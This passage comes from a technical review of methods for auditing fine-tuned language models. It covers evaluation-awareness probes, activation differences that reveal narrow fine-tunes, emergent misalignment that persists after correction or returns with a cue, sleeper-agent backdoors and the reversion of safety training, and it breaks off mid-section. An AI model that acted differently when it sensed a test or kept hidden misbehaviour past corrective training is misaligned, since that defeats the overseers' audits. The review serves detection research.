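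Directions from irrelevant fine-tunes are the hardest test because they contain whatever is common to fine-tuning in general, but the number of models limits how small the p-value can be. If the shift projects further onto the flattery direction than onto any of the k irrelevant ones, the p-value is 1/(k + 1), the smallest possible, so reaching 0.05 takes 19 fine-tunes. Few investigators will train that many, but even three or four would reveal a large generic component. The model trained on C then B is usually a more direct check, because it shows whether irrelevant training moves activations along u itself.

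A behaviour may occupy several directions. The shift is then compared with random subspaces of the same dimension, because a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of a shift's squared length, where d is the number of entries per activation. In a small model with 128 entries, 32 random directions would contain a quarter of it and 100 would contain 78%. Jiang deleted directions in a transformer trained on the bracket task. Deleting 32 directions found by successive probes removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which directions were deleted.

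### Random probes in two studies of evaluation awareness

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compares a direction in Llama-3.3-70B with random probes. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for the answers (A) "Yes" and (B) "No" to questions such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. Its AUROC for separating test prompts from real use was 0.816. Random probes at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The comparisons with prompt length and special characters support the result more than the random probes do, because each tests a specific alternative explanation.

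The researchers drew the random probes from a Gaussian distribution matched to the statistics of the trained probe's weights. This does not match the covariance of the activations, so the control is probably close to isotropic. The comparison also slightly favours the trained probe, because the researchers chose its layer out of 80 by AUROC on the same dataset that produced the 0.816, and made no such choice for the random probes.

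*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* has isotropic controls, with ten random directions at every layer of six models. They stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 throughout. The average had to be near 0.5 in any case, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. What carries information is the spread around it, which was narrow at every layer, so choosing the best layer can't explain the trained direction's scores above 0.7. (One appendix describes the test prompts as fixed across the ten repeats and another as resampled, which leaves it unclear whether the spread includes the choice of prompts.)

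The spread need not be narrow in other studies. As the number of dimensions grows, a random direction picks up less of the difference between two groups, but the activations also vary less along it, and the two effects cancel. If variance is spread over many axes, the separation along a random direction, in standard deviations, is about

z ‖δ‖ / √(total variance)

where z is again a standard normal number. If the group averages lie half as far apart as a typical activation lies from its group's average, one random direction in six will have an AUROC above 0.64 and another one in six will be below 0.36. Comparisons of texts that differ a lot, such as code and conversation, can easily reach that point, and a single random probe would then be a poor control.

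Random directions changed the conclusion of a second test in the same study, of whether a prompt's projection predicts how openly the model remarks on being tested. Each model answered 1,000 prompts three times, and a judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers from 0 to 3. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. The strongest for a random direction in the same model was 0.134, and in four of the six models the random directions did better than the real one. This baseline was the maximum over layers and ten random seeds, so it allowed for the choice of the best layer, which the first comparison had not done explicitly. Without it, a correlation of 0.188 over 3,000 answers would usually pass for a weak but real effect. The researchers concluded that the projection hardly predicts what the model says about being tested.

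### Reading projections layer by layer

A projection measured at every layer gives a profile, which most often rises towards the output. This shape alone cannot show the depth at which the model stores the behaviour or identify a training stage, because the change from ordinary fine-tuning almost always grows with depth. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) ran 240 fine-tunes on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including a state-space model and a recurrent network as well as transformers. For each run, Billa compared activations on 290 fixed inputs before and after training, at seven depths between 10% and 100% of the network, and fitted a straight line to the amount of change. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods and −0.03 in the other.

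How much of the change occurs at the last depth depends mostly on the architecture. The last of the seven depths accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and nearly all of it in OPT, but only 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base. A jump in the flattery projection at the final layer of a GPT-2 model is therefore weak evidence of a change specific to flattery.

Billa centres both sets of activations, rescales them and finds the rotation that aligns them best before measuring the remaining difference. Unlike a projection, this measure would be zero if training had moved every activation by the same amount along the flattery direction, because centring would remove the shift. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 2 models, which showed the same late rise, is more relevant evidence for average shifts.

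Layers near the output receive larger updates during training, and Billa tested whether that explains the slope. After each training step, he rescaled every layer's update so that its size was one thousandth of the size of the layer's weights, without altering its direction. If unequal updates were the whole explanation, the slope should vanish. For further training on ordinary text prediction, the slopes were:

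| Model | Arrangement of each layer | Ordinary updates | Equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In a sequential layer, the attention part passes its result to a second network, while in a parallel layer both read the same input and the model adds their outputs. The table suggests that the late concentration comes largely from unequal updates in small parallel models, and from the network itself in sequential models. This pattern did not hold in larger models, where equalised updates gave a slope of 0.099 in the sequential OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in the parallel Pythia-1.4B. Changing the training objective to SimCSE, which trains a model to give two noisy copies of a sentence similar activations, made the slope negative or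 close to zero in all four models in the table. None of Billa's runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so developers would have to test those separately.

A developer who can retrain stage A could use equalised updates to find out whether a late rise depends on the optimiser, at the cost of one additional run per model. A cheaper approach is to put the length of the shift and the irrelevant stage next to the projection at every layer. The numbers below are invented, for a model with 32 layers, and give differences from the skipped-stage model:

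| Layer | Length of the shift | Projection onto flattery | Cosine | Projection after C then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 31 | 12.0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The projection is highest at layer 31, but training on the irrelevant dataset C raises it nearly as much there. The part of the shift specific to A is therefore 0.10 at layer 31, compared with 0.45 at layer 16. Activations also grow with depth, which inflates projections at late layers. Random directions drawn separately at each layer will reveal this inflation.

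The last point on a profile may not be a measurement of the residual stream. Jiang notes that the standard implementation of Pythia models, when set to return the activations of all layers, applies a final normalisation step to the last set before returning it. This puts those values on a different scale from the rest, which alone may explain a jump or drop at the end of the curve.

### Directions that drift during training

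A projection onto a fixed direction can follow a trace only while the model continues to represent the behaviour along that direction. If later training turns the direction so that its cosine with the old one is c, a shift of size m along the new direction projects to only cm on the old one. The evaluation-awareness directions of the smaller Olmo 3 base model and its later stages have a similarity of 0.72, so a fixed direction from the base model would register 72% of any later shift along the new one. If half of an effect survived stage B while the direction turned by that much, R would be 36% instead of 50%.

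Similarities between checkpoints can overstate how stable a direction is. The researchers computed the direction from the same 16 pairs at every stage, so the quirks of those pairs affect every version of it. This may account for some of the 0.998 similarity between the stages after supervised fine-tuning. A fairer test splits a larger set of pairs into two random halves and computes a direction from each. It compares the cosine between one half's direction at the first checkpoint and the other half's direction at the second with the cosine between the two halves' directions at a single checkpoint. If the two cosines are about equal, the direction has not measurably changed.

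A direction's effect can also change while the direction itself stays stable. When the researchers added the evaluation-awareness direction to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it wrote, the model's remarks about being tested became more frequent or more explicit. The largest increase grew from one training stage to the next, even after the direction had stopped changing. The same projection may therefore have different consequences at different checkpoints.

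Such drift may be specific to the direction under study, or it may be part of a wider change in the activation space. Nabi measured both in the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. He tracked the direction that separates mathematics problems from factual questions and, without using the labels, how much each prompt's activation changed. The direction and the activations were both stable in early layers and changed most in the middle and late ones. This is a reason to check a few unrelated directions alongside the chosen one, because a turn they all share isn't evidence of a change specific to the behaviour.

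Directions can drift quickly. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko studied this in weights rather than activations. They trained a small transformer on several tasks, continued on one task until the model lost another, and then retrained briefly on the original mixture, which restored the lost task. The recovery did not stay within a fixed plane for that task in weight space. The plane computed before the forgetting contained almost none of the recovery movement, the plane computed just after it contained only a modest part, and the useful directions changed substantially within 100 training steps. In small GPT-2 models with LoRA, the first few steps of recovery predicted the rest much better, and their span contained 77% of the total movement. Some of that overlap is guaranteed, because the total includes those steps.

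Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for one step on true and false statements and recorded the average change in activations. This change had a cosine of about 0.58 with a direction they had built separately by contrasting true statements with false ones. With 896 entries per activation, that is 17 standard deviations above chance by the isotropic rule. However, both vectors are averages over similar statements and could share a few high-variance axes, so covariance-matched directions would be a more informative comparison. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call the result preliminary, but it lends some support to the assumption behind prompt-based directions, that a contrast between texts can point the same way as a change through training, at least over a single small step. The two could diverge over a full fine-tuning stage, which can have thousands of steps.

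## Identifying an unknown fine-tune from activation differences

Projecting activations onto a flattery direction only helps an investigator who already suspects flattery. An auditor who has a model from before and after a training stage, but none of the training data, may not know what to look for. The average difference between the two models' activations can provide a first hypothesis. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues translate this difference into words and text with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens.

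### From a vector to words

The method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's and average the differences separately at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each of the five average vectors into words.
4. Add each vector to the later model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and see how the answers change.

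Averaging works because most of the activation difference on any one text is specific to that text and largely cancels over many texts. If this text-specific part has a typical length of 5, averaging over 10,000 texts reduces it to about 5/√10,000 = 0.05, so a constant shift of length 1 would stand out. Some models have the same start token before every text. Because an activation doesn't depend on later tokens, each model's activation at the start token is the same for all 10,000 texts, and so is the difference between the models there.

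For the third step, Minder and colleagues mainly use an existing tool called Patchscope. They give the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats a few words, as in "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with the average difference. The model's next-token predictions show which words this difference resembles. Because the example words can influence the result, the researchers use three sets of them and keep only tokens that rank high with all three.

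The procedure rescales the average difference vector to the typical length of an activation before inserting it. It then tries 30 multiples of that length, and a second language model picks the one that gives the most coherent list of words. The words therefore don't indicate how large the shift was. Even a negligible difference would be scaled up and produce some words, so an auditor should report the original length of the average difference alongside them. Running the procedure on a pair of models whose training is known would also help.

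The middle layer is a compromise because, in two small models, the words became more relevant towards the last layer, but adding the vector to the activations there influenced the answers less.

### Two examples

One of the test models was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On random web text, the average difference between its activations and the original model's translated to "stocks" as the most likely word, followed by "these", "options", "investments" and "high". With this difference added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks and doubled returns. A language-model agent investigating the fine-tune concluded that it covered speculative investing and stock trading, and that the model recommended taking risks even outside finance. A grader that knew the training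 objective gave this description 5 out of 5.

The agent did less well on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. The most likely words were "Culinary", the Korean for "you" and "masterful", and the same request for a joke produced a muddled cake recipe. The agent's description identified technical baking instructions but scored only 3, because higher grades require specific false claims, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. This is what we would expect if the vector represents what the training documents have in common, since they all share a topic but a particular claim may appear in only some of them.

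### How often the agent succeeded

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six hid a secret word in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

The agent, GPT-5, received the translated words and the model's answers to 20 requests, with and without the added vector. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents in the comparison group received the normal answers but nothing derived from activations.

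| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 (broad objective) | Grade of at least 4 (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Agents with activation differences therefore identified the broad objective more than twice as often as agents without them. Minder and colleagues also describe them as over 30 times better at specific details, but that ratio depends on very few successes by the agents without activation differences, which succeeded 1% of the time. One model in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model, and would mean one or two successes. The gap of 29 percentage points is a safer summary.

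A grade of 2 is a lenient standard. For false facts, the agent only has to identify the topic, and for harmful advice, it only has to identify the topic or recognize that the advice is bad. The benefit of activation differences also depended on the kind of model. Agents without them did very well on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal their training. But the overall advantage doesn't seem to depend on one agent or grader, since replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or using different graders made no credible difference.

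### A constant shift learned from uniform data

Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss on all of them by permanently shifting its activations towards baking. Nothing in the training data penalises the model for making the same shift on text about other subjects.

If this is right, undoing the shift should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's projection onto the average difference with the earlier model's:

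h′ = h(fine-tuned) − [(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) · u] u

Here u is the average difference scaled to length one. If the fine-tuned model's activation has a projection of 1.3 onto u and the earlier model's has 0.6, the fine-tuned activation moves back by 0.7 along u and stays the same in every perpendicular direction.

On the fine-tuning data, the loss rose clearly in all three models, so the models were using the shift to predict that data. On web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected for overfitting. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but replacing the activations along unrelated directions raised it about as much, so this result is inconclusive.

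As a control, Minder and colleagues used 64 unrelated directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens in chat text. Isotropic random vectors would have been too weak a control, because changes along them may barely affect the later layers. Differences between real activations are a stricter control, much like the covariance-matched directions used to judge projections. In Qwen and Llama, replacing the activations along these differences changed the loss very little.

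### Mixing in unrelated data, and its cost

The overfitting explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. With equal numbers of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With two web texts per document, adding the vector no longer made answers noticeably more similar to the fine-tuning data, although some relevant words still appeared in Qwen.

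Mixing web text into the training data may also make the model learn less of what the developer wanted to teach it. Minder and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, open questions and comparisons between a true and a false account to measure how far the models had adopted the false facts. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also adopted the false facts less fully. The trace may have weakened partly because the model learned less. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of the false facts as their traces weakened, so their results are better evidence that more varied data itself weakens the trace.

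Other remedies worked less well. Training a Qwen model on fewer documents weakened the trace but also the false facts. Removing the average differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning left substantial traces in all three models.

Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers who build model organisms mix in as much unrelated training data as they can without losing the intended behaviour. A detection method that works only on models trained without this mixing is probably detecting a by-product of uniform data.

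The weak traces of broader fine-tunes also fit the overfitting explanation. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions, the words from the activation differences were no more relevant to chat than the baselines, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one token position in Qwen. They also tested three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or remote-sensing images. These had only faint traces, but an agent that relied on the activation differences alone did better than one given 50 prompts but no activation differences.

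Letting the agent send five prompts removed that advantage. It could send only text, and it often got distracted by describing imaginary images and asking the models to describe them back. An auditor who finds no readable words therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't fine-tuned, and an automated agent can form a correct first impression but fail to use it.

### Comparing with an older model

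The study can't show whether the trace of a narrow fine-tune survives further training, because that fine-tune was the last stage in all 33 model organisms. Minder and colleagues did try a different and harder comparison. An auditor may have a published base model but not the chat model that the developer fine-tuned. For five false facts in each of two small models, they therefore subtracted the activations of the original base model. The difference then has two parts:

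h(fine-tuned) − h(base) = [h(fine-tuned) − h(chat)] + [h(chat) − h(base)]

The second part comes from chat training, which changes a model in many ways unrelated to the false facts. The trace was weaker in this comparison, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor therefore doesn't need the checkpoint from immediately before the narrow stage, at least for fine-tunes as uniform as these. The result also shows that a broad earlier stage doesn't hide a narrow later one. When the hidden stage is the earlier one, the order is usually reversed, with narrow training first and broad training after it.

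### Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, such as information useful for making weapons. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) tested whether it leaves traces when a model answers questions unrelated to the removed knowledge. The original and unlearned models each wrote 100-token answers to 3,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The researchers then looked for shifts along the activations' main directions of variation, found by singular value decomposition.

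The result depended on the unlearning method. Negative preference optimization, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, visibly shifted the final-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the first of these directions. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted material, caused no such shift in the final layer, although shifts did appear in other activations. A test at the last layer alone would therefore miss some unlearned models.

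Because each model wrote its own answers, the activations also reflect differences in the text. Classifiers almost perfectly distinguished the answers of models trained with negative preference optimization from those of the original models, so the shift in activations may add little information beyond the answers themselves. Running both models on the same prewritten answers would have avoided this problem. Like the Activation Difference Lens, the comparison requires the original model.

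### Tracing a change in behaviour to training examples

An investigator with access to the training data can also look for the examples that caused a change. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) does this for a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After direct preference optimization, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The checkpoint from before that stage refused them. Nobody had planted the fault, so it is a more realistic test case than a narrowly trained model organism.

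Each training example consisted of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. Xiao and Aranguri computed one vector for the change in behaviour and one for each example:

v(behaviour) = ā(new answer) − ā(old answer)

v(example) = ā(accepted answer) − ā(rejected answer)

Here ā is the average activation over the tokens of an answer, always measured in the checkpoint from before the stage. Unlike the Activation Difference Lens, which compares two models on the same text, this method compares two texts in the same model. An example whose vector has a high cosine similarity to the behaviour vector should have pushed the model towards the new behaviour.

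The behaviour vector was averaged over 150 requests that the later checkpoint answered harmfully only when given a formatting instruction, and that the earlier checkpoint did not answer harmfully with or without one. Adding this average to the earlier checkpoint's activations at layer 20 raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29% when a formatting instruction was present, and hardly changed it without one. The vector is therefore fairly specific to the fault.

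A high similarity doesn't show that an example caused the fault, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the training data and repeated the preference stage from the earlier checkpoint. In many of the top-ranked examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They therefore tried swapping the two answers as well as removing the examples. For comparison, they also ranked examples at random, by how similarly they would change the weights (the gradient method), and by a language model's toxicity ratings. With the original data, 7.63% of answers to 120 test prompts were harmful. With modified data, the percentages were:

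| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Removing the 30,000 examples ranked highest by activations, about 8% of the dataset, cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. This is good causal evidence that these examples, as a group, contributed to the fault. But some of the effect of swapping is not specific to them, since swapping the labels of 30,000 random examples also lowered the rate of harmful answers, to 4.96%. Swapping that many labels also reduced mathematics scores by a few points, regardless of the ranking.

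The evidence that activations give the best ranking is weaker. They did best with 30,000 examples, but the gradient method was far ahead with 12,000 swaps. The confidence intervals, mostly ±0.2 to ±0.5 points, reflect variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The three random removals should have had little effect, yet their results differ by 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps between methods could easily be chance. Activations have a clearer advantage in cost. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity ratings, not counting the work of building the behaviour vector.

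Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviour changes without specifying one in advance. They computed the similarity between behaviour vectors for random user prompts and vectors for random training examples, then clustered the results. The clusters included bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. In the preprint, they present the formatting-instruction fault as something they found with this method. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same study published by Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, they are more careful and do not claim that clustering alone would have identified the fault. They tested the causal method on only one harmful behaviour in one model family, because retraining requires data and checkpoints that few developers release.

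## What remains after later corrective training

The hardest case for an auditor is the one in the running example, where one stage teaches a model something bad and a later stage corrects it. Most research on this sequence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated contexts. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Most of the studies count misaligned answers after the correction. A few measure activations or weights, and their results don't always agree with the counts.

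### How quickly the answers recover

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure coding answers, then corrected it by fine-tuning on either secure code or correct health advice. They tested the model with 44 questions that might provoke misaligned answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. After 35 steps of corrective training, with four examples per step, the model corrected with secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time (a single ambiguous answer), and the one corrected with health advice did so 0.5% of the time.

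Recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour became less frequent but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while training on the same subject reverses more of what the model originally learned. If so, in the running example, training on plain answers about towns would erase more of the flattery than training on plain answers about recipes.

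*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* varies the subject of the training data more systematically. It combines three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and every prompt has both an aligned and a misaligned answer. Most pairings of harmful and corrective training ended with few misaligned answers. The task strongly affected where misalignment spread but had little effect on how well a correction worked.

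The low averages after correction could hide misalignment that remains on a few kinds of prompt. The test set has 240 prompts from 29 subject areas, divided evenly among the four tasks. If the subjects are equally common, each combination of subject and task has about two prompts. Misaligned answers in only one combination would raise the average by less than one percentage point.

### Longer answers can look like a lasting correction

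Very fast recoveries may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Some runs went risky, safe, risky, and others safe, risky, safe. About 40 safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misaligned answers. The model then seemed immune, because it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again.

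But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again, and they saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They also state in the abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but they give no rates in the text to support this, and the caption of the relevant plot still describes realignment soon after the change. Their evidence for an effect of length is therefore stronger for the apparent immunity than for the speed of realignment.

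Answer length could confound a test on activations in the same way. If a direction partly represents answer length, corrective training on long answers could change the projection simply by teaching the model to write more. Matching the lengths of the answers that define the direction avoids this, and so does matching answer lengths across the two training datasets.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

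A corrected model may also pass standard tests because the tests don't resemble the data from which it learned to misbehave. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string. The prompt resembles the coding data but doesn't ask for anything harmful.

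After training on 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Each fine-tuned rate is based on 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three training runs, so there were about ten misaligned answers with the prompt and about one without. Chance in sampling the answers probably doesn't explain the difference. But most of the misalignment came from two of the eight questions, and there were only three runs, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a different benign dataset and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

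Putting the benign data last seems to remove far more of the misbehaviour than mixing it in. When Dubiński and colleagues combined both kinds of data in one stage, GPT-4o still looked aligned on the plain questions, but with the coding prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. In the longest two-stage experiment, the 6,000 insecure examples were about 38% of all the data, but the rate was only 0.41%. The training settings differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a more than fiftyfold difference.

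The 0.41% counts as a trace of the insecure code only if a model with the same benign training but no insecure code scores lower. Dubiński and colleagues compare it mainly with the original GPT-4o, which went through neither stage. Their mixing experiment also includes models trained only on benign data, which are the study's closest match to a model that skipped the insecure code.

An independent attempt to reproduce the effect shows why this comparison matters. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 10,000 benign conversations, with no harmful stage, intending it as a well-behaved control. Before this training, none of the model's answers were misaligned, with or without the system-prompt sentence that introduces it as Qwen. Afterward, 5.0% were misaligned with the sentence and 2.1% without it. The software had inserted that sentence into every training example by default.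 Two more training runs gave similar results.

An early test included a model trained on bad medical advice before the same benign training. It gave 3.3% misaligned answers, while the benign-only model gave 4.7%, so this comparison shows no excess misalignment from the harmful stage. Someone who compared the first model only with the original model would have attributed the whole 3.3% to the bad advice.

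This doesn't refute Dubiński and colleagues. Their cue resembles the insecure code rather than the benign conversations, so benign training has no obvious way to make a model sensitive to it. The Qwen effect also came from 18 practical questions written by the experimenter and was almost absent on the standard eight, where the average gap was 0.04 percentage points. Part of the effect reflects a difference in coherence, since the scoring excluded incoherent answers, which were more common with the sentence. Over all answers, the gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Still, benign training alone produced conditional misbehaviour at about twelve times the rate that Dubiński and colleagues found after insecure code.

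In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and found that this behaviour could survive later safety training. They also found that simple linear probes could predict when such a model was about to misbehave. Those probes distinguish prompts within one model. They don't test whether the model went through the harmful training, and a low score on a prompt without the trigger is no evidence that the model avoided it. In the later work on conditional misalignment, triggers arise without anyone planting them, which makes it harder to choose test prompts. An investigator who suspects a particular dataset should therefore include prompts that copy its format as well as its subject.

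### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They measured how much each feature's activation on the 44 questions rose after harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. Then they added each of those features' directions to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned.

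The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their main comparison. Subtracting its direction from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misaligned behavior. If corrective training left this feature's activation elevated, the remaining trace would therefore lie along a direction that can affect the model's answers.

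In the main text, Wang and colleagues track realignment through the model's answers, not through this feature. In two of their other experiments, the feature was raised in models that scored 0% on the standard misalignment test. It rose substantially when 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, and it was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. A score of 0% therefore can't be taken as evidence that the feature is low, but none of these models had gone through corrective training, so the results don't show what remains after it.

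The result at 5% matches one from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models trained with only 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to format answers as Python strings. The two studies diluted the insecure code with different benign data, but the raised feature and the conditional misbehaviour may be signs of the same change. Measuring the feature in a model that misbehaves this way, with and without the request for Python strings, would test this directly.

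If a model trained on insecure code and then corrected with health advice had a higher toxic persona activation than the original GPT-4o, either stage of training could be the cause. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original GPT-4o on correct health advice alone and on secure code alone, and neither model became misaligned. These comparisons are useful, but each model was trained on 6,000 examples, whereas the correction used about 140. A proper control would be the original GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same 35 steps of health advice.

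Features that become less active during harmful training are also worth tracking. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature with the largest drop relative to a control model is associated with explanatory text. Many of the others that fell are associated with advice or answers to questions. Corrective training could lower the toxic persona feature without fully restoring these features, and an investigator who tracked only the toxic persona feature would not notice.

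### Drift back towards an earlier state

Safety training is a corrective stage, and later training on harmless data can weaken its effects. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that large early training stages have a lasting influence on a model, so later training moves it part of the way back to its state before the correction. They test this with a direction defined by training history.

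The starting point is the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had safety training. To represent the state before that training, Poppi and Lukas built a stand-in by fine-tuning the pretrained base model for 50 steps on helpful conversations, with refusals filtered out. They then averaged each model's activations at layer 31 over 16 harmful prompts. Writing m for this average, the reversion direction and the later drift are

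v = m(stand-in) − m(start) and Δ = m(after T steps) − m(start)

The choice of stand-in hardly affected the direction. Six stand-ins built with different seeds and training methods gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.82.

Poppi and Lukas then fine-tuned the starting model on general instructions, code or mathematics, with two runs for each. The cosine between Δ and v averaged 0.429 after one step and 0.647 by step 20, and was still about 0.65 at step 100. For comparison, the cosines between the drift and 10,000 isotropic random directions had a standard deviation of 0.0157, almost exactly the 1/√d expected for d = 4,096, and a 99th percentile of 0.037. All 24 measurements of the cosine between Δ and v were above that percentile.

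Isotropic directions are an easy baseline to beat, so the study's stricter test is more convincing. It used nine stand-ins and nine fine-tuning runs, and measured the drift on prompts not used to compute the direction. For the random baseline, Poppi and Lukas took the difference between a stand-in and the starting model on each prompt, subtracted the average difference, and summed the remainders with random signs. These directions keep the covariance of the differences but not their common shift.

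They fixed their criteria after four pilot runs and then trained five more. In those five, the movement along v divided by the total length of the path averaged 0.295. For 10,000 random directions, the 95th percentile of the same ratio was 0.068, more than twice what isotropic directions would give, and none reached the observed value.

The drift along v is therefore real, but it needn't mean that an earlier state attracts the model. Both v and Δ are calculated by subtracting the starting model's activations. Suppose safety training added a component s to those activations. The stand-in never had s, so v contains −s. If harmless training removes part of s, Δ also contains some −s, and the cosine is positive even if no earlier state attracts the model. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their stricter baseline can't exclude average components shared by the stand-ins and the fine-tuned models.

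In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the drift aligned more closely with the direction towards a helpful stand-in (cosine 0.53 to 0.78) than with the direction towards the raw base model (0.35 to 0.57). This seems to favour a return to the helpful state in particular, but the stand-in and the drifting model had both just trained on ordinary instructions, which could explain the closer match.

Poppi and Lukas also ran a version with a true ancestor. They trained a stand-in further on code alone, then on general instructions or mathematics. The drift during this last stage had a cosine of 0.56 with the direction back to the stand-in after one step, and 0.50 after 100 steps. In this version, that direction is exactly the reverse of the change made by the code stage, so unrelated training began to undo that change from the first step. The cosine doesn't measure how much of the change was undone.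 If the drift were a tenth as long as the change, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that only 5% of the change had been undone.

### What happens when the drift is blocked

To test whether the drift affects behaviour, Poppi and Lukas repeated the fine-tuning on general instructions with a penalty for moving along v:

loss = task loss + λ max(0, p)², where p = Δ·v / ‖v‖

Movement away from v, or perpendicular to it, costs nothing. A separate model judged the answers to 100 harmful requests after 100 steps. The percentages of harmful answers were:

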